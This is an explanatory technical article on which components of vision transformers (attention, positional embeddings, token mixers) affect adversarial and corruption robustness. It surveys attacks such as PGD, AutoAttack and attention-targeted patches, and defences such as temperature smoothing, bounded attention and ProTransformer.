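# Which parts of a vision transformer affect its robustness: attention, positional embeddings and token mixers

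## Parts of a vision transformer and how robustness is measured

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and processing them as a sequence, as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), changing the transformer, an architecture for text, as little as they could. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, their networks came close to or beat the best convolutional networks (CNNs). CNNs slide small learned filters over the image and had dominated computer vision until then.

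Vision transformers and CNNs both misclassify some images that a person would still recognise. Robustness is the ability to avoid such failures, and it has two main kinds. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered within a fixed limit, and corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, weather or compression. Vision transformers did well on both in early comparisons with CNNs, and *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) attributes their corruption robustness to the long-range connections that self-attention provides. But transformers differ from CNNs in many other ways, including how they are trained. Researchers therefore use ablations to find out which part is responsible. They remove or replace one component, keep the rest the same, and measure how robustness changes.

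### From image to label

Models trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, usually take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels divide such an image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The patch embedding multiplies those numbers by a learned matrix to produce a token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. In ViT-Base, the smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a token also happens to have 768 entries.

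The network then puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197 tokens. It also adds a positional embedding to each token, which is a learned vector that differs for each position. Without these embeddings, the network would receive what Dosovitskiy and colleagues call a bag of patches, with no record of where each patch was in the image.

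The tokens now pass through twelve blocks of identical structure. Each block has two halves:

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z'' = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a two-layer feed-forward network that works on one token at a time, using the same weights for every token. In ViT-Base, it expands each token's 768 features to 3,072 and then reduces them back to 768. This is called channel mixing because it combines the features (channels) within a token. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard mean and spread. The "+ z" terms are residual connections, which add the input of each half to the output of its operation.

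After the last block, the network represents the whole image as a single vector. This is either the class token, which has gathered information from the patches through attention, or the average of the patch tokens. A final layer turns that vector into 1,000 scores, called logits, and the highest one gives the label.

The patch embedding is linear, so a given change to the pixels of one patch shifts that patch's token by the same amount whatever the picture shows. The positional embedding is a constant, so it cannot enlarge the change. Channel mixing can enlarge or shrink it, but only inside that token. Within the blocks, self-attention is the only operation that can carry the change from one patch to another, which is a good reason to suspect that it affects robustness, for better or worse.

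### Scaled dot-product attention

Self-attention multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, they enter one formula, in which d is the length of a query or key:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For a given token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, including its own. A large product means a close match. The layer divides the products by √d and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Without the division, the products would grow with d, and large inputs push softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish.

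A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. ViT-Base has 12 heads with d = 64. Each head computes a new 197 by 197 table of weights for every image, whereas a trained convolution applies the same filter weights to every image.

### The MetaFormer template

Attention fills one slot in the block, and other operations fit the slot too. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, made this explicit by writing the block with the slot left open:

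$$Y = \text{TokenMixer}(\text{Norm}(X)) + X, \qquad Z = \sigma(\text{Norm}(Y)W_1)W_2 + Y$$

Here σ is a nonlinear function and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the channel mixing. The template is called MetaFormer. The model is a transformer if the token mixer is self-attention, and an MLP-like model if it is a spatial MLP (a feed-forward network applied across the patches with fixed weights). The token mixer can also be pooling or depthwise convolution, which applies a separate small filter to each channel.

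Yu and colleagues hypothesised that the template contributes more to these models' performance than the particular mixer does. To test this, they used about the weakest mixer available, plain averaging over neighbouring tokens, and the resulting PoolFormer reached 82.1% on ImageNet-1k. DeiT-B reached 81.8% with about 50% more parameters. DeiT is a vision transformer that Touvron and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k alone, in sizes Ti, S and B (5.7, 22 and 87 million parameters). It is the baseline in most of the ablations on robustness.

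PoolFormer differs from DeiT-B in more than its mixer, since it also shrinks its token grid in four stages while DeiT keeps one grid throughout. A fairer comparison is with the Pyramid Vision Transformer, which uses attention in a similar staged layout. Its medium version scored 81.2% with 44 million parameters, against 81.4% for a PoolFormer with 31 million. The hypothesis therefore still holds, at least for accuracy on ordinary images. Yu and colleagues did not claim that the mixer is unimportant, and their argument concerns performance on clean images, so whether it also applies to robustness needs separate testing.

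### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may change. In the usual white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole network. The attacker may add a perturbation δ to the image x, provided its size stays within a budget ε. Under the l-infinity norm, the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. With ε = 4/255, the standard choice for ImageNet, none of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image may change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the standard leaderboard for this kind of work, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute that exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly.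 This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

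$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Their explanation of why so small a change works starts from a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. The budget per pixel stays tiny, but the effect grows with the number of pixels.

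FGSM takes one step, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that its designers wanted speed and did not aim for the best possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, and after each one it moves the image back inside the permitted set if it has strayed out (the projection Π):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

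*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier attacks failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network with trial perturbations.

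### Adversarial training

The most reliable known way to raise robust accuracy is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

At each training step, the attack carries out the inner maximisation by perturbing the current batch of images, typically with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed batch, which updates the weights to reduce the loss.

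Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models listed on RobustBench. Their accuracy averaged 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.52 points lower than that of standardly trained networks with matching architectures.

Standard training minimises the loss on the training images but doesn't constrain it on images whose pixel values differ slightly. An iterative attack can adjust 150,000 input values, so it nearly always finds a change that moves an image across the decision boundary. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 3.0 in that paper's units reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 (a common CNN) from 76.13% to 0.13%, and that of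 an adversarially trained one from 57.90% to 35.16%.

An ablation on standardly trained networks would therefore be useless at such budgets, since every variant would have near-zero accuracy. Researchers use smaller budgets instead. Mao and colleagues used FGSM and five-step PGD at ε = 1/255, and DeiT-S kept 16.7% accuracy under PGD. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reports that an adversarially trained DeiT-S keeps 37.9% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Because the second figure comes from a different attack at four times the budget, the gap between the two badly understates the effect of adversarial training.

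### Weak attacks and masked gradients

Every attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, so a weak attack overstates it. The adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The overstatement varies between networks, so a weak attack can also rank them incorrectly. Debenedetti and colleagues compared a medium and a large version of XCiT, a transformer whose attention runs over channels. The large version scored higher than the medium one under ten-step PGD (52.22% against 51.50%) but lower under the first component of AutoAttack (46.14% against 47.58%).

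A worse failure is gradient masking, in which the gradient vanishes or points in an unhelpful direction although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Croce and Hein show that simply multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this. The predictions stay the same, but the probability of the predicted class moves towards 1. Every term in the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then gets close to zero, and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, PGD had almost no gradient to follow for this reason, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work again. Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

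The softmax inside attention can saturate in the same way. A modification that sharpens the attention weights might therefore weaken the attacker's gradient without making the network any more robust, so results under FGSM alone are suspect when the ablated component is attention itself. Debenedetti and colleagues checked for this problem by raising ε step by step and confirming that accuracy fell smoothly to about zero. They also looked at Square Attack, which masking does not affect in this way, and found that it did not succeed on any of the 2,344 images that had withstood the other attacks.

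### Corruptions and shifts in the data

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of algorithmic corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Its usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption c, one adds up the network's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN; mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage:

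$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A lower score is better, and a score of 100 means a model does as badly as AlexNet. DeiT-Ti's score of 71.1 in tests by Mao and colleagues is therefore relative to AlexNet, not the percentage of images it got wrong.

Three more test sets contain images that differ from the training photographs but have not been corrupted by an algorithm. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ResNet-50 therefore scores 0.0% on it, and comparisons between transformers and CNNs on this set are slightly unfair to CNNs. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains only sketches, so colour and texture help little. All three sets are scored by accuracy.

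Corruptions test a model's average-case robustness, while attacks test its worst case, and a model can do well on one without doing well on the other. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise of size ε added to every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% misclassified by an undefended network. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise mostly cancels out when a unit sums its inputs, but an attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that every change adds to the total.

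### Reading an ablation

If a modified transformer scores five points higher under attack than the original, the gain may come from the new component or from anything else that changed with it.

The training recipe is the largest of these confounders. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained the small XCiT twice, once with the heavy data augmentation usual for transformers and once with light augmentation, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a gradual increase of ε. AutoAttack accuracy was 28.70% with the first recipe and 41.78% with the second, so differences of a few points between networks from different papers are weak evidence about architecture. The recipe also confounds corruption scores, because some of the image changes in RandAugment, a standard augmentation for transformers, overlap with those in ImageNet-C.

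Even when two variants are trained with the same recipe, a difference between them may arise because the recipe suits one better. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got very poor accuracy when they first replaced the class token with average pooling, but the two worked about equally well once the pooled version was trained with a different learning rate.

A model's size also affects its robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that a larger network resisted one-step attacks better even after ordinary training. In tests by Mao and colleagues, DeiT-S had an FGSM accuracy of 40.7%, compared with 22.3% for DeiT-Ti, which has the same design but a quarter of the parameters. A test of a component that adds parameters therefore needs a control model of equal size.

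Clean accuracy also affects robust accuracy, because a network that classifies more images correctly without an attack has more correct classifications that can survive one. Retention, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, roughly corrects for this. DeiT-Ti scores 72.2% on clean images and 22.3% under FGSM, so its retention is 22.3 / 72.2 = 30.9%. A hypothetical variant with 76.0% clean and 23.5% robust accuracy would gain 1.2 points under attack, but its retention would also be 30.9%, so the gain would be no larger than expected from its higher clean accuracy.

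The retention ratio can mislead in the other direction, because it rises when clean accuracy falls. Mądry and colleagues saw adversarial training reduce small networks to giving the same answer for every image. On ImageNet, such a network would have a clean accuracy of 0.1% and a retention of 100%.

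## How self-attention passes on or suppresses a perturbation

The effect of a change in one patch on the other tokens depends on how far the patch's own token shifts and how much weight that token has in their updates. In self-attention, a perturbation can alter both the shift and the weight.

### The value path and the logit path

For one head and one token that is collecting information, the attention formula reads:

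$$z = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

Here s_j, the attention logit, is the scaled dot product of the collecting token's query with the key of token j. Now let some other token k change slightly. Its value vector moves by δv_k. Its key moves too, which changes its logit by δs_k. The derivative of softmax is ∂a_k/∂s_k = a_k(1 − a_k) for the changed token's weight and ∂a_j/∂s_k = −a_j a_k for every other weight. Any weight that token k gains therefore comes from the others, in proportion to what they had. Putting these derivatives into the sum gives, to first order:

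$$\delta z \approx \underbrace{a_k\,\delta v_k}_{\text{value path}} + \underbrace{a_k\,(v_k - z)\,\delta s_k}_{\text{logit path}}$$

Along the value path, the perturbation changes the token's value v_k but not its attention weight a_k. Along the logit path, it changes the weight, which moves the output z towards v_k or away from it. A mixer with fixed weights has only the value path, because training fixes a_k for all images. The logit path also has no effect when v_k equals z, so a token with an average value can gain weight without changing the output. To exploit the logit path, an attacker needs a token with both an unusual value and a high logit.

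The changed token's own output has an extra term, Σ a_j(v_j − z)δs_j, because the change in its query shifts all of its logits. This term affects only one of the 197 outputs, but it is the one that breaks the mathematical guarantees discussed below.

Suppose 196 patch tokens have equal logits, leaving the class token aside. Each then has a weight of 1/196, about 0.5%. If the logit of token k rises by 5, its weight becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 195) = 148/343, or about 43%, and the output moves 43% of the way towards its value vector v_k. The first-order formula, which is the kind of linear estimate that gradient attacks rely on, predicts a move of only 5/196, or 2.6% of the way. That is too low by a factor of about 17 because softmax is exponential.

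If the logit falls by 5 instead, the token's weight drops from about 0.5% to about 0.003%. Suppressing a single bad patch therefore helps little, because its weight was already small, whereas amplifying one can do a lot of harm. Suppression helps more when many patches are bad. If 98 of the 196 tokens are corrupted and their logits are 2 lower than the rest, their combined share of the average falls from 50% to 12%.

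Ordinary noise rarely raises a logit by 5. ViT-Base divides the dot product of query and key by √d, which is 8. If a query has length 8 and a key changes by a vector of length 5 in the query's direction, the logit rises by 8 × 5 / 8 = 5. If the change is in a random direction, the logit typically moves by about 0.6, as often down as up, and a rise of that size takes the weight from 0.5% to only about 1%. This mechanism can therefore be dangerous under attack even if it is harmless under noise.

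### Patches corrupted by noise, blur and weather

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested the same networks on both corrupted and adversarial patches. They compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 and DeiT-Ti with ResNet-18, which are similar in size, and trained the ResNets with the same recipe as DeiT. For the corruption test, they took 10,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly and applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, to a random subset of each image's 196 patches. For the adversarial test, they replaced whole patches with pixels optimised over up to 10,000 steps to make the network misclassify the image, with no limit on how visible the change was. The fooling rate is the percentage of initially correctly classified images that the network then misclassified.

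| Patches changed | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 96 corrupted | 7.4 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 31.6 |
| 160 corrupted | 22.1 | 43.4 | 35.8 | 56.4 |
| 196 corrupted (all) | 38.9 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 61.3 |
| 1 adversarial | 61.5 | 30.6 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| 2 adversarial | 95.4 | 59.3 | 95.8 | 73.8 |
| 4 adversarial | 100 | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 |

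The transformers did better at every number of corrupted patches. Their lead was about 21 points with 160 corrupted patches, but only 11 and 5 points when all 196 were corrupted. This fits the idea that attention shifts weight to cleaner patches, since none remain when every patch is corrupted. It doesn't prove that idea, because corrupting individual patches also creates sharp edges along the patch grid, and a convolution's filters cross those edges while a patch embedding never does.

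Gu and colleagues also traced attention with Attention Rollout, which combines the attention tables of successive layers into one map. DeiT attended less to corrupted patches that covered the main object. ResNet's feature maps looked almost the same as on the clean image, so ResNet treated the corrupted patches like ordinary ones.

Maps like these show that attention and robustness changed together, not that one caused the other. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports an experiment that directly varied, in steps, how much the rows of the attention map duplicate one another. The largest change covered half the difference between networks trained by distillation and networks trained by fine-tuning, but robustness at matched accuracy did not change with it. This rules out row duplication as the cause, at least over the range tested. It leaves open whether down-weighting particular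 bad patches helps. A separate argument for attention's robustness, which treats attention as an information bottleneck, belongs in the discussion of fully attentional networks.

### Adversarial patches

The order reversed on adversarial patches, which fooled the DeiT models more often than the ResNets. A single patch covering 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. The gap persisted when Gu and colleagues made the attack harder. When they limited the change to the patch to an imperceptible level, the attack fooled DeiT-Ti on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, the fooling rates were 24.9% for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50.

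Several measurements tie this weakness to the way a transformer handles tokens. A successful patch mostly stopped working when it was moved by one pixel, but kept part of its effect when it was moved by 16 pixels, so that it exactly filled the neighbouring token. On DeiT-Ti the fooling rate was 2.5% after a sideways shift of one pixel and 29.2% after a shift of 16, while on ResNet-18 it stayed below 1% in both cases. Attacks fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images when the patch could be lined up with the token grid and on 47.9% when it could not. The patch's location in the image hardly mattered on DeiT, whereas on ResNet patches near the centre were much more effective, even for images whose main object was in a corner.

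Gu and colleagues conclude that the patch captures the attention. Their derivation assumes that the patch's attention weight gets close to 1, but their measurements show a weaker effect. They used the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels to measure how much each part of the image influenced the network. The patch held 2.0% of the total gradient in DeiT-S, about four times its share of the image's area, against 0.4% in ResNet-50. Pixel gradients are only a rough guide to attention weights, though, because a linear estimate can badly miss a large change in weight, as the worked example showed.

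The better evidence that attention is responsible comes from replacing it with a different mixer. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same kind of patches as DeiT but mixes them with fixed weights, and Gu and colleagues measured a fooling rate of 31.4% for it, close to ResNet-50's. Normalisation can also make a large difference. In their tests on CIFAR-10, adding group normalisation to a ResNet-18 that already had weight standardisation raised its fooling rate from 51.3% to 71.1%. DeiT and ResNet normalise their features differently, but DeiT and MLP-Mixer both use layer normalisation, so normalisation alone can't explain why the fooling rates of DeiT and MLP-Mixer differ.

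Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. In a window of 49 tokens, a logit rise of 5 would give one token 76% of the weight, so a patch can capture attention more easily within a window than across the whole image. But this affects only the tokens in that window. Swin also shifts its windows between layers, so the patch shares a window with different tokens each time, and Gu and colleagues suggest that this makes an effective patch harder to build. How far attention reaches therefore seems to matter, as well as how it depends on content.

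In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) let the attacker change the tokens with the largest loss gradients. When the attacker could change one 16 by 16 patch with no limit on the pixel values, ResNet-101 kept 49.5% accuracy, MLP-Mixer 26.9%, ResNet-50 19.9%, DeiT 17.3% and ViT 13.6%. The ranking agrees with that of Gu and colleagues, but the evidence is much weaker because the test used 300 images and existing models with different training histories. ResNet-50's lead over the best transformer, a distilled DeiT at 17.9%, is only six images. ResNet-101's lead is too large to be chance, but it could come from differences in training.

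MLP-Mixer's advantage disappeared when Joshi and colleagues let the attack alter five tokens but limited each pixel change to 1/255. Its accuracy was 6.0%, compared with 15.3% for ViT and 32.9% for ResNet-101. The two paths may explain this. Replacing a token outright can change its key enough for softmax's exponential to matter, and a fixed-weight mixer has no such exponential. A tiny change acts mostly through the value path, which MLP-Mixer also has. The transformers were also about as robust as ResNets, or more so, against patches smaller than a token. Neither experiment tested MLP-Mixer against an attacker who can change the whole image.

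### Attacks aimed at the attention logits

These patch attacks used the gradient to maximise the error in the class scores. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) shows that in trained ViTs and DeiTs, the part of this gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. An attack such as PGD therefore treats the weights as nearly constant and works mainly through the values, even where changing the weights would do more damage.

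They then used artificial tokens drawn from a normal distribution to test what makes the attention weights easy to capture. The attacker could change one token and succeeded if its weight was at least 0.99 for at least 95% of the queries. The attacker needed a smaller change as the query and key matrices grew, as the number of dimensions rose, and as the tokens' mean moved away from zero. A mean far from zero pushes the queries into one cluster and the keys into another, so moving a single key towards the queries makes it the best match for nearly all of them.

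The largest singular value of the combined query and key matrix limits how far the matrix can stretch a vector. This value was 0.80 in the first layer of a randomly initialised model, but 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term to the usual loss to increase the attention logits for the patch's key across all heads and layers. It uses the logits before softmax, so a saturated softmax can't shrink the term's gradient. A variant targets only the class token's query. They placed one 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and ran 250 steps of PGD. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly; "momentum" means each step also uses an average of earlier gradients.

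| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-B at 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| PGD | 55.1 | 13.5 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| PGD, class-token term | – | 2.6 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| PGD, momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| PGD, momentum, class-token term | – | 0.1 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

The high-resolution DeiT-B looks more robust than ResNet-50 under plain PGD, but less robust when the attack uses momentum. The attention term made the attack much stronger against ViT-B but only slightly stronger against DeiT-B, where momentum helped far more. So much of DeiT's apparent robustness came from a weak optimiser, and the small gradient through the attention weights explains only some of it.

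The comparison with ResNet-50 deserves some caution. Gu and colleagues found that a patch in the corner is a poor attack on a CNN, and Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a central patch could do more damage. The networks also came from different training runs, unlike the matched pairs that Gu and colleagues used.

Attacks on detection transformers have an even larger effect. DETR finds and labels objects by running a CNN and then passing its feature map through a transformer as a sequence of tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, under 0.64% of the image, near a corner. The patch covered one token out of at least 625, and they directed the first attention layer towards that token. They scored detection by mean average precision (mAP), where 100 is perfect, and excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch.

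For DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone, the ordinary attack reduced mAP from 54.4 to 31.8, and adding the attention term reduced it to 2.1. The attention term alone, which ignores the detector's output, also reduced it to 2.1. Disturbing attention was therefore enough for a patch in the corner to hide objects across the whole image. With a ResNet-50 backbone, mAP was 21.0 under the combined attack and 29.5 under the attention term alone, so the attack's effect depends heavily on the features that enter the transformer. These results come from a small sample of 100 images.

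*Corrupting Attention* (2026) takes the same approach to newer detectors in this family, some of which compute attention in other ways. It optimises the perturbation against the encoder's attention map, regardless of how the map is computed, so the attack extends to other forms of attention and replacing the dot product is not a defence by itself.

### Smoothing the weights

If the danger is one token taking most of the weight, an obvious remedy is to make that harder. Gu and colleagues divide the attention logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

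$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/T}}$$

At T = 2, a lead of 5 shrinks to 2.5, and the token's share of attention falls from 43% to 6%. In the reported experiments, smoothing reduced the success of adversarial patches on DeiT at several temperatures and rarely lowered clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, but made almost no difference to Swin.

An attacker who can double the logit lead to 10 is back at 43% of the attention, so smoothing makes capture harder but doesn't prevent it. Gu and colleagues attacked the smoothed networks through the class scores, and Attention-Fool would be a harder test. Smoothing should also give up some protection against noise, because it makes attention less able to ignore corrupted patches. In the earlier example, where 98 corrupted tokens had logits 2 below the rest, a temperature of 2 raises their share of the attention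 from 12% back to 27%.

Robust training may produce a similar effect without anyone setting a temperature. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined vision-language models, which match images with text, after training them to resist attacks. Their first attention block had become nearly insensitive to its input, which makes it close to a mixer with fixed weights. The analysis estimated each head's contribution to accuracy under attack using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding that head to different combinations of the others. The most helpful heads attended to blank white regions, while the attention patterns of heads that slightly reduced robustness followed the objects. This pattern appeared under more than one defence. It suggests that models become robust partly by learning to close the logit path, at least in the first block.

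### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

A proof of robustness, which no attack can supply, needs a limit on how much the network can enlarge any change. A function is L-Lipschitz if a change in its input never changes its output by more than L times as much. For a classifier with a known L, measuring changes in Euclidean length, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\text{highest class score} - \text{second highest}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

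can change the label. For a linear layer, L is the largest singular value of its matrix, and L for a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses the extra term from the changed token's own query. Suppose each token is a single number, with one token at zero, half of the others at +R and half at −R. The token at zero has a zero dot product with every token, so it weights them all equally and its output is zero. Moving it up slightly shifts its weights towards the tokens at +R, and its output changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the tokens, which is about R². Spreading the tokens ten times further apart therefore makes the output a hundred times more sensitive, and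 R has no upper limit.

A working vision transformer still has finite sensitivity, because pixel values are bounded and layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens that reach each attention layer. Kim and colleagues note that dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded domain. However, that constant depends on the size of the domain and can be very large. The singular values of 61 and 175 that Lovisotto and colleagues measured enter the logits directly, so they increase the constant further.

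Many analyses therefore bound the sensitivity only near a given input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, collects several of these local bounds, which grow with the number of tokens and the size of the input. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) argues that a useful local bound should also depend on the attention weights at that input, because the softmax derivative depends on them. The derivative is zero when one token has all the weight, 1/N when N tokens share it equally, and reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens have half each. A small change can therefore shift attention most in a head that splits its weight equally between two patches. But a low derivative limits only the effect of small changes. In the worked example, equal weights have a derivative of only 1/196, yet raising one token's logit by 5 still gave that token 43% of the weight.

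### Attention with a bound

Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that does have a global constant. L2 attention replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that the weight is

$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i W^Q - x_j W^K\|^2}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. A very distant token now gets almost no weight, and this cancels the effect of its extreme value. With dot products, a query of zero gives every token the same weight however extreme it is.

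The resulting bound is finite but loose. In Euclidean distance, it grows roughly as √N log N, where N is the number of tokens. With 197 tokens and d = 64, the part of the formula that doesn't involve the weight matrices is about 24 per layer. Even if the matrices contributed only a factor of 1, the bound over twelve layers would exceed 10¹⁶, and dividing a margin by that number gives a certified radius too small to be useful. Kim and colleagues tested the design on language modelling, where they needed a bound to make attention invertible, but not against attacks on images.

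Later designs change more of the network. LipsFormer replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity, layer normalisation with simple centring, and ordinary residual connections with weighted ones. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Lipschitz Thinking* and know of no transformer certified as robust to perturbations comparable in size to those certified for convolutional networks. They consider bounded attention better suited to stabilising training than to certifying robustness.

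Designers of transformer-like networks with certified robustness have tended to remove attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) starts from ShiftViT, which replaces attention with a fixed shift of features between neighbouring positions, and reports the best certified robustness for a transformer-based model at the time. LipNeXt, which Brau and colleagues describe, also mixes tokens by shifting. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it can't enlarge a perturbation. These results don't show that attention is less robust in practice, since, as Brau and colleagues point out, a network can be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it.

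Other designs restrict attention in ways that might help against real attacks, but without certifying robustness. *QUEST* (2026) puts the keys on a sphere, so that a token can't raise its logit by having a longer key, and lets the query set how sharp the attention weights are. With ViT-Ti and the DeiT training recipe, it was more accurate than standard attention under FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and SPSA, which estimates gradients by querying the model. An earlier design, Elliptical attention, had the best robustness until then but reduced clean accuracy from 72.50% to 71.53%. Combining the two designs gave better robustness and clean accuracy than Elliptical attention alone. The networks had only standard training, so these results are weak evidence of how the design would perform after adversarial training.

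### Replacing the weighted average

Bounding or smoothing the logits leaves the average itself untouched. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that the attention output solves a weighted least-squares problem:

$$z = \arg\min_z \sum_j a_j\,\|v_j - z\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives back z = Σ a_j v_j. Squared distance penalises a distant point heavily, so one outlying value can drag the whole solution towards it, just as one extreme income distorts a mean. Statisticians deal with this by using a penalty that grows more slowly, and Hou and colleagues do the same. Their most effective version uses the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which stops growing beyond a distance γ. They solve the new problem by repeating this update a few times, starting from the ordinary attention output:

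$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\, 0\right)$$

Any token further than γ from the current estimate gets a weight of zero. The layer can be added to an existing transformer without retraining.

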